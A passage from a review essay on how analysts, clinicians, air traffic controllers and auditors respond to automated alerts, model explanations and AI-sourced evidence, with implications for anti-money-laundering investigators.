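Given these costs, blocking a sale is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above 80 / (80 + 300), or about 21%. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses the same calculation for computer security alerts. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as investigating a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 9% chance of being real. The paper tests its proposal in a simulation that assumes how analysts behave, so the results provide no evidence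 about how people respond.

The calculation is still useful for compliance because it shows why people who agree about the evidence might disagree about what to do. An investigator who thinks that missing a launderer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation should escalate any alert with more than a 2% chance of being justified. If 7% of the alerts are justified and nothing distinguishes one from another, the investigator should escalate all of them. A better explanation of the score would not settle a disagreement with a manager about how much worse it is to miss a launderer than to escalate unnecessarily, though the manager may think the investigator is failing to use the software properly.

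### More certain, but no better

After each decision, the analysts rated how confident they were. They gave the top rating to 12% of decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. With explanations, the figure rose to 27% for SHAP, 33% for TreeInterpreter and 36% for LIME. They also gave a high rating to the information they had 54% of the time with the score and 68% of the time with LIME.

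Analysts were most certain with LIME, but they also lost the merchant the most money with it. The higher loss may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra certainty came from better decisions. Analysts also didn't act more certain, since they escalated about as many transactions as they did with the score alone.

Analysts noticed that the fake explanations were poor and rated the information they received as worse than the data alone, although they still had the same data and score. But they didn't escalate more often. A questionnaire would therefore have shown a large difference between real and fake explanations that hardly appeared in the analysts' decisions.

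This is a problem for studies that rely on ratings. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) asked 24 professionals, some with compliance experience, to rate two explanations of suspicious cryptocurrency transactions for trust, clarity and similar qualities. Developers can learn from such ratings which explanation people like, but not which would help those people catch more crime. Written rationales from language models may widen the gap between how well an explanation is rated and how much it helps, since *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) found that a coherent rationale could create misplaced confidence.

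### Would money-laundering investigators behave the same way?

The 2022 experiment had only three participants, who were the partner organisation's entire staff of fraud analysts, and they treated the explanations differently. In interviews afterwards, one said they would consider explanations more carefully if these consistently fitted their experience. Another stopped using explanations that made no sense and so worked faster. The third read and double-checked the explanations, but expected to speed up if they came to trust them. With so few people and such different habits, the average result is weak evidence of what a department of 200 would do.

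Another weakness is that every analyst began with the data alone, then received the score, then the explanations. Some of the improvement with the score might therefore come from practice. Practice can't easily explain why analysts slowed down again when they received explanations, but it may explain why SHAP, the first explanation they saw, slowed them most. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually got better at ignoring explanations. Practice can't account for all of the rise in confidence, since confidence dropped when the analysts reached the fake explanations at the end.

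Most of the researchers behind the 2021 experiment, and several behind the 2022 one, worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software. Feedzai presumably has an interest in showing that a model's score is useful. It has a less obvious interest in showing that popular explanation methods don't help, so that result is more believable than if it came from someone promoting a rival method.

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports an earlier experiment in which people processed alerts with and without SHAP explanations. It found no significant difference in performance. Participants' recorded reflections suggested that the explanations affected how they reached decisions, but that the model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence.

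Money-laundering work differs from fraud review in ways that could make explanations either more or less useful. A 15-second delay matters to a fraud analyst who decides in under a minute, but not to an investigator who spends two hours on a case. An investigator may also have to review months of account activity, and an explanation that points to the right week could save time. But the fraud analysts said that in their normal work they regularly get feedback on cases they have misjudged. Money-laundering investigators seldom do, so they could rely on a misleading explanation for years. The fraud experiments can't show which effect is larger.

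### Consumers who had to spot a lender's mistakes

An explanation may help people notice one kind of error and distract them from another. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues tested this for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, in *Credit where credit is due* (2025). They showed 8,860 UK adults five imaginary loan applications decided with an algorithm's help. Two decisions were correct and three were wrong, and participants earned money for correctly accepting or challenging them.

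Each participant saw one of four explanations. The simplest described all the data available to the algorithm, whether or not it had used them. Another showed only the inputs it had used, with their importance and direction, much like a feature attribution. A third combined elements of both, and the last added the exact rule behind the decision. The table shows how often people spotted each error with the simplest explanation, and how many percentage points higher or lower the rate was with each of the others.

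| The algorithm's error | Description of the data | Important inputs | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It used wrong data about the applicant | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| It relied too heavily on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| It ignored a relevant input | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

When the algorithm had used wrong data, participants could see that the explanation didn't match the applicant's profile. Showing them the important inputs helped slightly. The other errors lay in the algorithm's reasoning. In one case it ignored an applicant's income of £280,000, and only 31% of the people who saw the rule challenged the decision, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

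Belton and colleagues suggest that people who can see the algorithm's logic check whether it followed that logic and stop questioning the logic itself. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, and each kind of error appeared in only one application, so some of the results may be due to the particular examples. But the overall effect is clear. People who saw the fuller explanations were more likely to feel confident about challenging a wrong decision (76 to 78%, compared with 72%), but their accuracy over all five cases was 3 to 7 points lower.

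This complicates the case for giving investigators facts they can check. An investigator who reads "Cash deposits tripled in March" can confirm the increase and escalate the alert without asking whether the model had any information about the customer's new branch. Trained investigators differ greatly from consumers judging imaginary loans, though, and might be better at remembering to ask.

### Security analysts who did better with explanations

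A small experiment with security analysts, who review alerts about possible computer attacks, had a more hopeful result. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested 12 analysts and 12 graduate students on 16 simulated alerts each. Participants were right 65% of the time when shown the model's confidence, 71% with a short written rationale, and 78% with a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have changed the model's recommendation. With a confidence bar and an optional rationale, they were right 82% of the time.

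The confidence display resembles the fraud analysts' score, so these results seem to contradict those of Amarasinghe and colleagues. But the experiment had no condition without AI help, and the paper doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were correct. If they were nearly always correct, any explanation that persuaded people to agree would have raised accuracy, even a misleading one. Rajhans also observed that novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically. This is weaker evidence than the fraud experiments because the sample was small, half the participants were students, and Rajhans works for a security vendor.

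Researchers can separate persuasion from better judgment by recording what people think before they see the AI's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), on attacks against drones, logs each operator's decision before and after the explanation. It separately measures how often operators correct their own mistakes and how often they stick to a correct answer when the AI is wrong. A bank could do the same by asking investigators for a provisional decision before showing them the score.

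### The explanations that analysts asked for

The best argument for explanations is that the fraud experiments tested a rather unhelpful kind. Analysts received a list of weighted inputs, mostly facts they could already see, for transactions that were difficult for the model. When Amarasinghe and colleagues asked what would help, the analysts wanted more context, including whether the highlighted reasons matched their own or their team's past decisions and how accurate such explanations had been on earlier transactions. They also wanted an easy way to check an explanation against the rest of the data, and one suggested putting everything important in a single window.

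If the alert on the new address came with a note that the team had reviewed 40 similar transactions in the past year and that 31 had turned out to be legitimate, the analyst would learn something the transaction itself doesn't show. A list that gives the new address 145 points can't provide this information, even if the list is accurate.

*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019), from the same team as the SHAP experiment, proposes a way to find such cases. The method compares alerts by their feature attributions, so two transactions count as similar when the same inputs drove their scores. Analysts get useful precedents without having to interpret the attributions.

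This is difficult to apply to money laundering because a bank mostly knows which alerts its investigators closed, whereas the merchant knows which of the 40 transactions were honest. If the investigators wrongly closed a certain type of alert last year, seeing those cases beside similar new alerts would encourage them to repeat the mistake. A bank could reduce this risk by showing only cases that a senior team had investigated thoroughly, though it would have fewer to show.

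Analysts may also need practice using explanations. They spent little time with each explanation method and received no feedback during the experiment, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth reading. Even if explanations don't help a bank's investigators, its auditors may need them.

### The missing experiment with money-laundering investigators

No published controlled experiment seems to have compared money-laundering investigators' decisions on alerts with and without explanations. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems*, a literature review, also identifies a gap in research on how people and AI systems work together in this field.

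The closest study is a master's thesis by Bagashvili (2025), *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, which studied 52 anti-money-laundering employees at a bank in Georgia. Each completed two tasks with a language-model assistant and two by hand, and the groups swapped which tasks they did with help. The tasks included reviewing a contract in Slovak and checking the background of someone who wanted to open an account. None involved deciding on an alert, and the thesis compared working with and without AI help rather than comparing different explanations. Another master's thesis, by Nguyen (2025), used synthetic money-laundering data, but its 10 participants wrote rules for labelling the data.

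*Detection, Attribution, Narration* reports that the share of justified alerts in the money-mule deployment rose from 61% to 89% after the bank replaced its rules with a model and written explanations. The bank introduced the model and the explanations together, so the increase doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. To find out, the bank would have to give some investigators the new alerts without the explanations.

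## Hospital drug alerts and the effect of frequent false alarms

The new alerts in the money-mule deployment were right far more often than the old ones. That could matter more than any explanation if people who see mostly false alarms stop taking any alarm seriously. The best evidence on this comes from medicine, and none of the people studied worked in compliance. But doctors and nurse practitioners, like investigators, are trained, answer for their mistakes, and reject most of the many automated warnings they see. Prescribing software also logs what they do with each warning, so researchers can count responses to hundreds of thousands of real alerts.

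### What it means to override a drug alert

Ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, can disturb the heart's rhythm. Suppose a doctor orders it for a patient who already takes another drug with the same risk. The software shows a drug-interaction alert, a warning that two drugs may be harmful together. The doctor accepts the alert by cancelling or changing the order, or overrides it by going ahead. Many systems prompt the doctor for a reason for overriding, such as "will monitor as recommended".

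A doctor who overrides a drug interaction alert might also order a heart tracing to make sure the patient is safe. The log records an override even though the doctor responded sensibly to the warning. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) gives this as one reason not to treat every override as proof of an irrelevant alert. Physicians in that evaluation overrode most of the alerts, yet 88% of the prescribers who answered its survey rated the system at least moderately useful.

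Logs can also overstate how often doctors follow alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) reports that many physicians who dropped an order after an alert later placed the same order again. It counted a dropped order as an override if the patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours.

### How many overrides are justified

Override rates are high almost everywhere. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found rates from 46% to 96%. Two later studies from Saudi Arabia found rates near the top of that range. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari found that physicians at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. *Retrospective descriptive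 assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that clinicians at two other hospitals overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts of all kinds.

But an override rate, like an investigator's dismissal rate, doesn't show which decisions were right. In 15 of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts, mostly pharmacists and doctors, judged whether overrides were justified. They approved 83 to 100% of overrides of drug-allergy alerts, but 0 to 84% of overrides of interaction alerts. (The review's summary gives wider ranges, but its table lists the extreme figures as override rates rather than approval rates.) Experts within a study usually agreed with each other, so the spread probably comes from differences in the hospitals' alerts and in each team's own criteria.

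Override rates can considerably overstate how often clinicians wrongly dismiss alerts, because some overrides are justified. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), Slight and colleagues studied 24,849 drug interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts. Reviewers examined 496 of these overrides and judged 68% appropriate.

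If that share held for all the overrides, then for every 100 alerts, clinicians accepted 40, rightly overrode 41 and wrongly overrode 19. If the accepted alerts were all correct, 59 alerts called for a change and clinicians rejected 19 of them. That is about a third, much lower than the 60% override rate. This estimate is rough because the 496 overrides came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. A third is still a lot, and some of the wrong overrides put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

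The correction can also make clinicians look worse. The review's table includes a study by Nanji and colleagues of outpatient alerts from the same three years, in which clinicians also overrode 60% of interaction alerts. The study's reviewers considered only 12% of those overrides appropriate. By the same arithmetic, clinicians wrongly overrode 53 of every 100 alerts, and rejected well over half of those that warranted a change. A manager who compared the two groups only by override rate would think they were equally good.

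Clinicians sometimes seem to use information that an alert leaves out. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before, but about 4% when the patient had not. Clinicians who had stopped reading the alerts would not have made that distinction. It is less clear whether they were right to override, because a patient who had taken a drug before may not have taken it safely.

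Only five of the 23 studies in the review looked at whether unjustified overrides harmed patients. All five found more adverse drug effects.

### Too many alerts, or too much of the same alert

Researchers commonly blame high override rates on alert fatigue, but the term covers at least two explanations. One is overload, in which people receive more information than they have time to sort through. Another is desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to a particular alert as they get used to it. Removing uninformative alerts should help with overload, while changing how an old alert looks might work better for desensitisation.

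Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccination that was due. A typical clinician saw more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them.

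The researchers couldn't review over a million alerts to see which were useful, so they used repetition as a stand-in. They counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats.

Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood that a clinician would accept a given reminder. This is a relative drop, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more per visit, and about 10% with two more. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a further 10% drop. But clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits were no less likely to accept reminders.

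Part of the effect of repeats could be simple arithmetic. Clinicians overrode 88% of the repeats of reminders they had already overridden, so a clinician who gets more repeats will accept a smaller share of reminders overall, even without alert fatigue. But if clinicians had rejected every repeat, going from 26% to 31% repeats would have lowered their acceptance by only about 7%, compared with the measured 10%. They accepted at least 12% of repeats, so the arithmetic effect was smaller still. The repeats probably also made them less receptive to other reminders. This isn't certain, because the margin of error on the 10% figure runs from 5% to 14%, and clinicians with many repeats may have differed in other ways.

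These figures apply only to reminders. Clinicians accepted under 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance could hardly fall further, and the results for those alerts were much weaker. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely, or defer to the software because they have less training in pharmacology.

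Responses to six newly introduced reminders gave no support for desensitisation. If people tire of an alert, their response should start high and then decline, but only one of the six showed that pattern. It was a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, many of whom would have had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season, which could explain the decline.

Six reminders are not many, though, and these clinicians were already receiving thousands of others, so they may have lost their sensitivity to reminders in general before the new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. The response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Desensitisation probably happens with some alerts, but the evidence for overload is stronger.

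### Matching responses to the alarm's record

Researchers can vary an alarm's accuracy in the laboratory while keeping everything else the same. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms of which 25, 50 or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, for example responding to roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest responded to nearly all of them or nearly none.

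Matching is a poor strategy if nothing distinguishes true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who responds to all of them is right 75% of the time, while someone who responds to a random 75% is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Matching looks even worse if missing a true alarm does more harm than responding to a false one.

Investigators can read the customer's file, so they don't have to choose at random, but their past rate of upholding alerts could still become something like a quota. An investigator who has upheld one alert in 14 for years might want unusually strong evidence before upholding two in a row, even though the first alert has no bearing on the second.

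People don't always discount bad alarms enough, either. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) had students sort items with the help of a warning light. The students only partly adjusted to how accurate the light was. They kept responding to worthless warnings throughout the experiment, and found these hardest to ignore when the warning was part of the display they were judging. The European bank put its risk level on the same screen as the alert, which might have made a poor label similarly hard to ignore.

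### What false alarms do to confidence in silence

Meyer's experiment also suggested that people trust a warning system in two ways. They respond to its alerts, and they take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. Researchers in this field call the first "compliance" and only the second "reliance". Meyer developed the distinction further in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004).

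In principle the two should be separate, because false alarms are a reason to doubt alerts, while misses are a reason to doubt the absence of an alert. At the made-up bank from earlier, only about 7% of alerts are justified, but 99.98% of the payments that raise no alert are innocent. Someone who works there could sensibly doubt nearly every alert and still assume that an unflagged payment is fine.

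People don't completely separate compliance with an alert from reliance on its silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a drifting ball with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures. One group's alert caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, so its silence always meant that nothing had failed. Another group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told both groups which kind of error to expect.

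Students whose alert gave false alarms took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.4 seconds for students whose alert was perfect. The false-alarm group eventually agreed with 93% of the true alerts, so they were apparently checking the gauge first. They also steered worse than students with no automated help, even before any alert had sounded. They seem to have kept looking at the gauge while the alert was silent, even though its silence was reliable. The group whose alert missed problems also steered worse than the group with a perfect alert, but responded to alerts just as quickly.

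Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, found much the same when the system made both kinds of error. They asked 60 students to look for a particular digit in blurred images, with a red cue for "threat" and a green cue for "no threat". In two groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time. The group whose red cue was right 95% of the time relied on the green cue, while the group whose red cue was right only 75% of the time didn't use it. Varying the green cue's accuracy in two other groups had no effect on how students responded to the red one.

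If bank staff behaved like these students, frequent false positives would also make them trust the system less when it raised no alert. That could be useful if it made tellers more willing to report odd customers themselves, but a teller may never see the alert queue. The students also found out after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a bank seldom discovers the payments its system missed. Staff could therefore keep relying on the absence of an alert because they rarely learn of a miss.

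### Air traffic controllers who did not ignore true alerts

The laboratory results don't always hold for professionals. Air traffic controllers get a conflict alert when two aircraft are on course to come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar records to examine 497 of these alerts at five facilities and classed 47% as false. Controllers at the facilities with the most false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones and no slower to respond to them, which suggests that the false alerts had not made them complacent. Their aircraft also came too close together no more often than those at the other facilities.

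This is probably because controllers were watching the radar themselves and had often dealt with a conflict before the alert appeared. Investigators have no equivalent of the radar screen and usually see a payment only because the software flagged it, so their attention depends much more on the alert.

These alerts were also much more accurate than a bank's, with more than half of them true. Some air traffic systems are far less accurate. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months and classed 313 as false. We can't infer from the finding of Wickens and colleagues how controllers there would treat the other two.

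Using radar records to identify false alerts avoided mistaking true alerts that someone ignored for false ones. A bank's false-positive rate can include this error. So can the estimate by Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, that 62% of conflict alerts at similar facilities were a nuisance, because it was based partly on how often controllers responded to them.

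### Removing and grading alerts

Hospitals have tried to regain clinicians' attention by showing them fewer alerts, but it is hard to tell whether this works. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that retired irrelevant alerts, after which its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Suppose the pharmacists had received 100 alerts and overridden 93. If the hospital removed 50 of those 93, they would override 43 of the remaining 50 alerts, or 86%. The rate can therefore fall this much without anyone paying closer attention.

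*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports on a machine-learning system that raised alerts on only 2.3% of 438,596 prescriptions. Clinicians accepted 57% of the alerts, a very high rate for this field. But the study had no comparison group, and doctors responded to some of the accepted alerts by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which is easier to agree to than changing a patient's treatment.

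Removing alerts seems to do little harm when they are bad enough. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) describes a hospital where 55% of the physicians surveyed admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. The hospital removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and what physicians prescribed did not change significantly. This suggests that those alerts had been having no effect. The prescribing figures don't show whether physicians then read the remaining alerts more carefully.

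Some alerts are badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) gives the example of an alert that reminded doctors to check a patient's usual medicines. The alert appeared too early if a doctor started this check before the pharmacists had done their part. A hospital that treated overrides of this alert as a sign of inattention would be training doctors when it needed to fix the alert.

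Other hospitals grade their alerts by severity. At the hospital in *Construction and refined management of a pre-prescription review system* (2026), alerts on outpatient prescriptions rose from about 115,000 in 2021 to 196,000 in 2024, and between 72% and 79% of them had the same grade. The paper credits the grades with drawing doctors' attention to prescribing standards, but a grade shared by about three quarters of alerts does little to help doctors choose between them. Even a high grade doesn't guarantee attention. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites a study in which physicians overrode 87% of interaction alerts in the most severe category. More than half of the alerts in that study involved ondansetron combined with another drug that affects the heart's rhythm.

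The most convincing recent result comes from *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (2026), which tested a single, narrow alert about antibiotics for sinusitis. Researchers first ran the alert silently, recording when it would have appeared without showing it to doctors. After they switched it on, the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, although doctors typically took only seven seconds to acknowledge the alert. The researchers also tracked other care for sinusitis, which did not change significantly, so a general improvement in treatment is less likely to explain the rise.

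A bank could copy this method by running a new rule silently and having a senior team review the alerts it would have produced. This would give the bank some idea of the rule's precision before any investigator had learned to ignore its alerts. Capping the total number of alerts, as U.S. Bank did, is a cruder way to shorten a queue and can remove valid alerts along with false ones.

### How investigators differ from clinicians

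Drug alerts interrupt clinicians who are doing something else. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), an interview study, one clinician said that they open a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and that an alert about something else is not a priority then. Reviewing alerts is an investigator's job, and those alerts are not objections to a decision the investigator has just made, as drug alerts are. Investigators therefore have fewer reasons to dismiss an alert on sight, and their dismissals are probably due less to bad timing and more to low precision.

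Compliance alerts also take longer to close than hospital alerts. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) cites a health system where 53,106 alerts a month took about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or roughly five seconds per alert. At the two Saudi hospitals, clinicians gave no reason for 38% of their overrides. An investigator normally has to write a comment on each alert they close, but written reasons can also become formulaic. Physicians in the study by Alanazi and colleagues chose "will monitor as recommended" for a third of their overrides, and an investigator can just as easily write "activity consistent with business profile" without looking closely.

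The findings on repeated alerts probably carry over best to compliance. A restaurant that deposits a lot of cash may set off the same rule every month, and an investigator who closed the alert in January and February is likely to close it in March after a quick look. Clinicians often override a drug alert for a similar reason, that the patient has tolerated the drug before. That is often good evidence, because a patient who reacted badly would probably have come back and said so. But if the restaurant is laundering money, nobody is likely to tell the investigator, and the two earlier closures show only that someone at the bank thought the deposits were innocent.

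## Auditors who received evidence from an AI system

Auditors, like money-laundering investigators, seldom find out quickly whether a judgment was right. An auditor tests how a client arrived at an estimate, such as a bank's expected loan losses, and proposes an adjustment if the figure looks wrong. Inspectors may later question the auditor's judgment, because these estimates have no objectively correct answer and managers can skew them in their own favour.

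Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, tested how auditors respond when their own firm's evidence contradicts a client's estimate. Auditors proposed smaller adjustments when they believed the evidence came from an AI system rather than a human specialist. This is algorithm aversion, which the staff at the European bank did not show. The details and figures here come from a 2019 conference version, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, so the published ones may differ slightly.

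### A bank that wanted no adjustment

The participants were 170 senior associates at the Big Four accounting firms, with an average of four years' experience. Each played the auditor in charge of a fictional client, Heartland National Bank. A bank sets aside an allowance for loans it expects will not be repaid, and a smaller allowance raises its reported earnings. The audit firm's evidence suggested that Heartland's allowance was too small and that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million.

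The disagreement was about collateral, the property a bank can take if a borrower doesn't repay. Prices had risen quickly, so many appraisals were out of date and both sides had adjusted them upwards. The audit firm used three indices of commercial property prices, while Heartland used only the two that rose fastest, which made the collateral look more valuable and the expected losses smaller. Heartland's managers said they were confident in their method and preferred not to change the figure. The participants then proposed an adjustment.

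Some participants learned that the audit firm's evidence came from its in-house valuation specialists, while others learned that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. The two groups read identical reports, and both read that the firm considered the source reasonably accurate and had approved it as audit evidence.

The researchers also varied how Heartland had updated its appraisals. In one condition, loan officers and credit analysts used their own judgment, drawing on recent sales and conversations with brokers. In the other, the bank applied detailed market data to every property. The 2019 version of the paper describes these processes as differing in structure, while the published article contrasts subjective with objective inputs. The table shows the average adjustment that auditors proposed.

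| Source of the audit firm's evidence | Heartland used staff judgment | Heartland used market data |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | $22.1 million | $19.8 million |
| AI system | $19.9 million | $11.2 million |

When Heartland used market data, auditors with the AI's evidence proposed adjustments that averaged $8.6 million (43%) less than those of auditors with the specialists' evidence. This is a large effect, about 0.8 standard deviations. The average adjustment in the AI group was only 40% of the $28 million that their own firm's evidence indicated. When Heartland used staff judgment, the gap was $2.2 million and could easily be due to chance.

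We can't be completely confident that this is underreliance, because nobody knows what the right adjustment was. But both groups had the same report and the same assurances about its accuracy, so the evidence itself can't explain why one group asked for a much smaller adjustment.

### Why objective inputs made a difference

Suppose Heartland holds an Indianapolis office building as collateral, and an appraiser valued it at $10 million at the end of September. In the example participants read, office prices in that city rose by 0.8% in October, 0.7% in November and 0.8% in December. The updated value is $10 million × 1.008 × 1.007 × 1.008, or about $10.23 million. An auditor can check every step of the calculation, which is reassuring, but the result still depends on which index the bank chose, and Heartland had left out the least favourable one. Managers had as much room for bias in this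 version of the case as in the other.

Auditors rated the evidence from Heartland, the client, as better when it used market data, whether their own firm's evidence came from the AI or from specialists. However, only the auditors with the AI's evidence proposed significantly smaller adjustments as a result. Auditors apparently gave less weight to the AI's evidence than to the specialists' when Heartland's case looked strong, rather than seeing that case as stronger because of the AI.

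A compliance investigator could face a similar choice when a model gives a high risk score to a customer who has a neat invoice for every deposit. An investigator who behaved like these auditors would more readily let the invoices outweigh a warning from the model than one from a colleague. This would help launderers, because they can also produce neat invoices.

The evidence that objective inputs matter is weaker than the evidence that the source matters. The researchers excluded 29 of the 199 auditors because, when asked afterwards, they wrongly identified where the firm's evidence came from or how Heartland had made its estimate. Twenty-one of the 29 had the AI's evidence, including 12 of the 47 in the group that proposed the smallest adjustments. With everyone included, the AI's disadvantage was no longer significantly larger when Heartland used market data. Researchers often exclude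 inattentive participants, but removing a quarter of one group may leave people who differ from the other groups in more than what they read.

### Distrust, inspectors or an easier life

Auditors may have discounted the AI because they generally distrust algorithms. If so, they should have proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from the AI in both versions of the case. They did, but the gap was small when Heartland used staff judgment. Given the margin of error, the true gap in that version could be as large as $6.5 million, or the AI's evidence could have led to slightly larger adjustments. The result only partly supports general distrust as an explanation, but doesn't rule it out.

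The auditors rated the AI as objective as the specialists but were more worried about its expertise. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for both ratings, and they concluded that it arose mainly because the source wasn't human. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence specificity and auditors’ heuristic responses to human and non-human specialists*, suggest that auditors use this fact as a mental shortcut, particularly when they aren't thinking carefully about the evidence.

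Another possibility is that auditors worry about defending their judgment to inspectors. They might expect to defend a calculation from market data more easily than the output of a system they can't question, which would explain why the AI lost most influence when the client's method was easiest to document. Banks have the same concern about their own loan-loss figures. According to Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans*, published in July 2026, the obstacle to letting AI make the final decision is whether a bank can explain the number afterwards. But worrying about inspectors could instead have led auditors to propose larger adjustments, because the US audit regulator has often criticised auditors for failing to consider specialists' evidence against a client's figure. The experiment didn't vary the chance of an inspection, so it can't show whether participants were thinking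 about inspectors.

Finally, auditors may discount the AI's evidence because doing so is convenient. Heartland's managers had said they wanted no adjustment, so an auditor who proposes a small one can expect a shorter argument. Participants also thought that managers would be harder to convince with the AI's evidence than with the specialists'. The results stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for this belief, which counts against convenience as the whole explanation. It doesn't rule it out, because one questionnaire answer is a crude measure of how much someone dreads a dispute, and participants didn't have to face a real client.

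Clients may be easier to convince than auditors expect. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which 115 financial executives, most of them chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers, considered an auditor's valuation of a patent. *How Do Financial Executives Respond to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that executives whose own companies used AI recorded larger adjustments when the auditor used it too. Auditors may therefore have less need to play down AI evidence to avoid an argument with such clients.

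*Man Versus Machine* shows that the source of the evidence affected auditors' proposals, but its design can't fully separate the three explanations. The following changes to the experiment would help, because each explanation predicts a different result.

| Change to the experiment | If auditors distrust algorithms | If they worry about inspectors | If they want to avoid a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
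| The firm's evidence supports the client | They find the AI's support less convincing than a specialist's | They prefer whichever support is easier to document | They accept the support from either source |
| Inspectors are certain to review the file | Little change | They discount the AI more | Little change |
| The client will accept any adjustment | Little change | Little change | They discount the AI less |

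The most useful of these changes is to have the AI support the client. In the original case, an auditor who distrusted the AI and an auditor who wanted to avoid conflict would both propose a small adjustment. If the AI agreed with the client, the distrustful auditor would remain doubtful, while the other would welcome its support.

Auditors also answer to their supervisors, who can be a more immediate concern than inspectors. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes a study in which some auditors learned that a supervisor thought their colleagues were too quick to see signs that an asset had lost value. When a more sophisticated tool was available, these auditors expected the supervisor to think better of them if they reached the conclusion the client wanted. The tool's sophistication made no difference when the supervisor worried that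 auditors were missing such signs. A better tool therefore does not necessarily make auditors more independent, since it can also make them feel safer giving the answer their supervisor expects.

*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) compares managers' decisions about running a business with their decisions about financial reporting, and considers how pressure to justify a judgment affects reliance on an algorithm. A bank could make a similar comparison by telling only some of its investigators that a senior colleague would review every alert they closed.

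### Auditors who felt their skills were out of date

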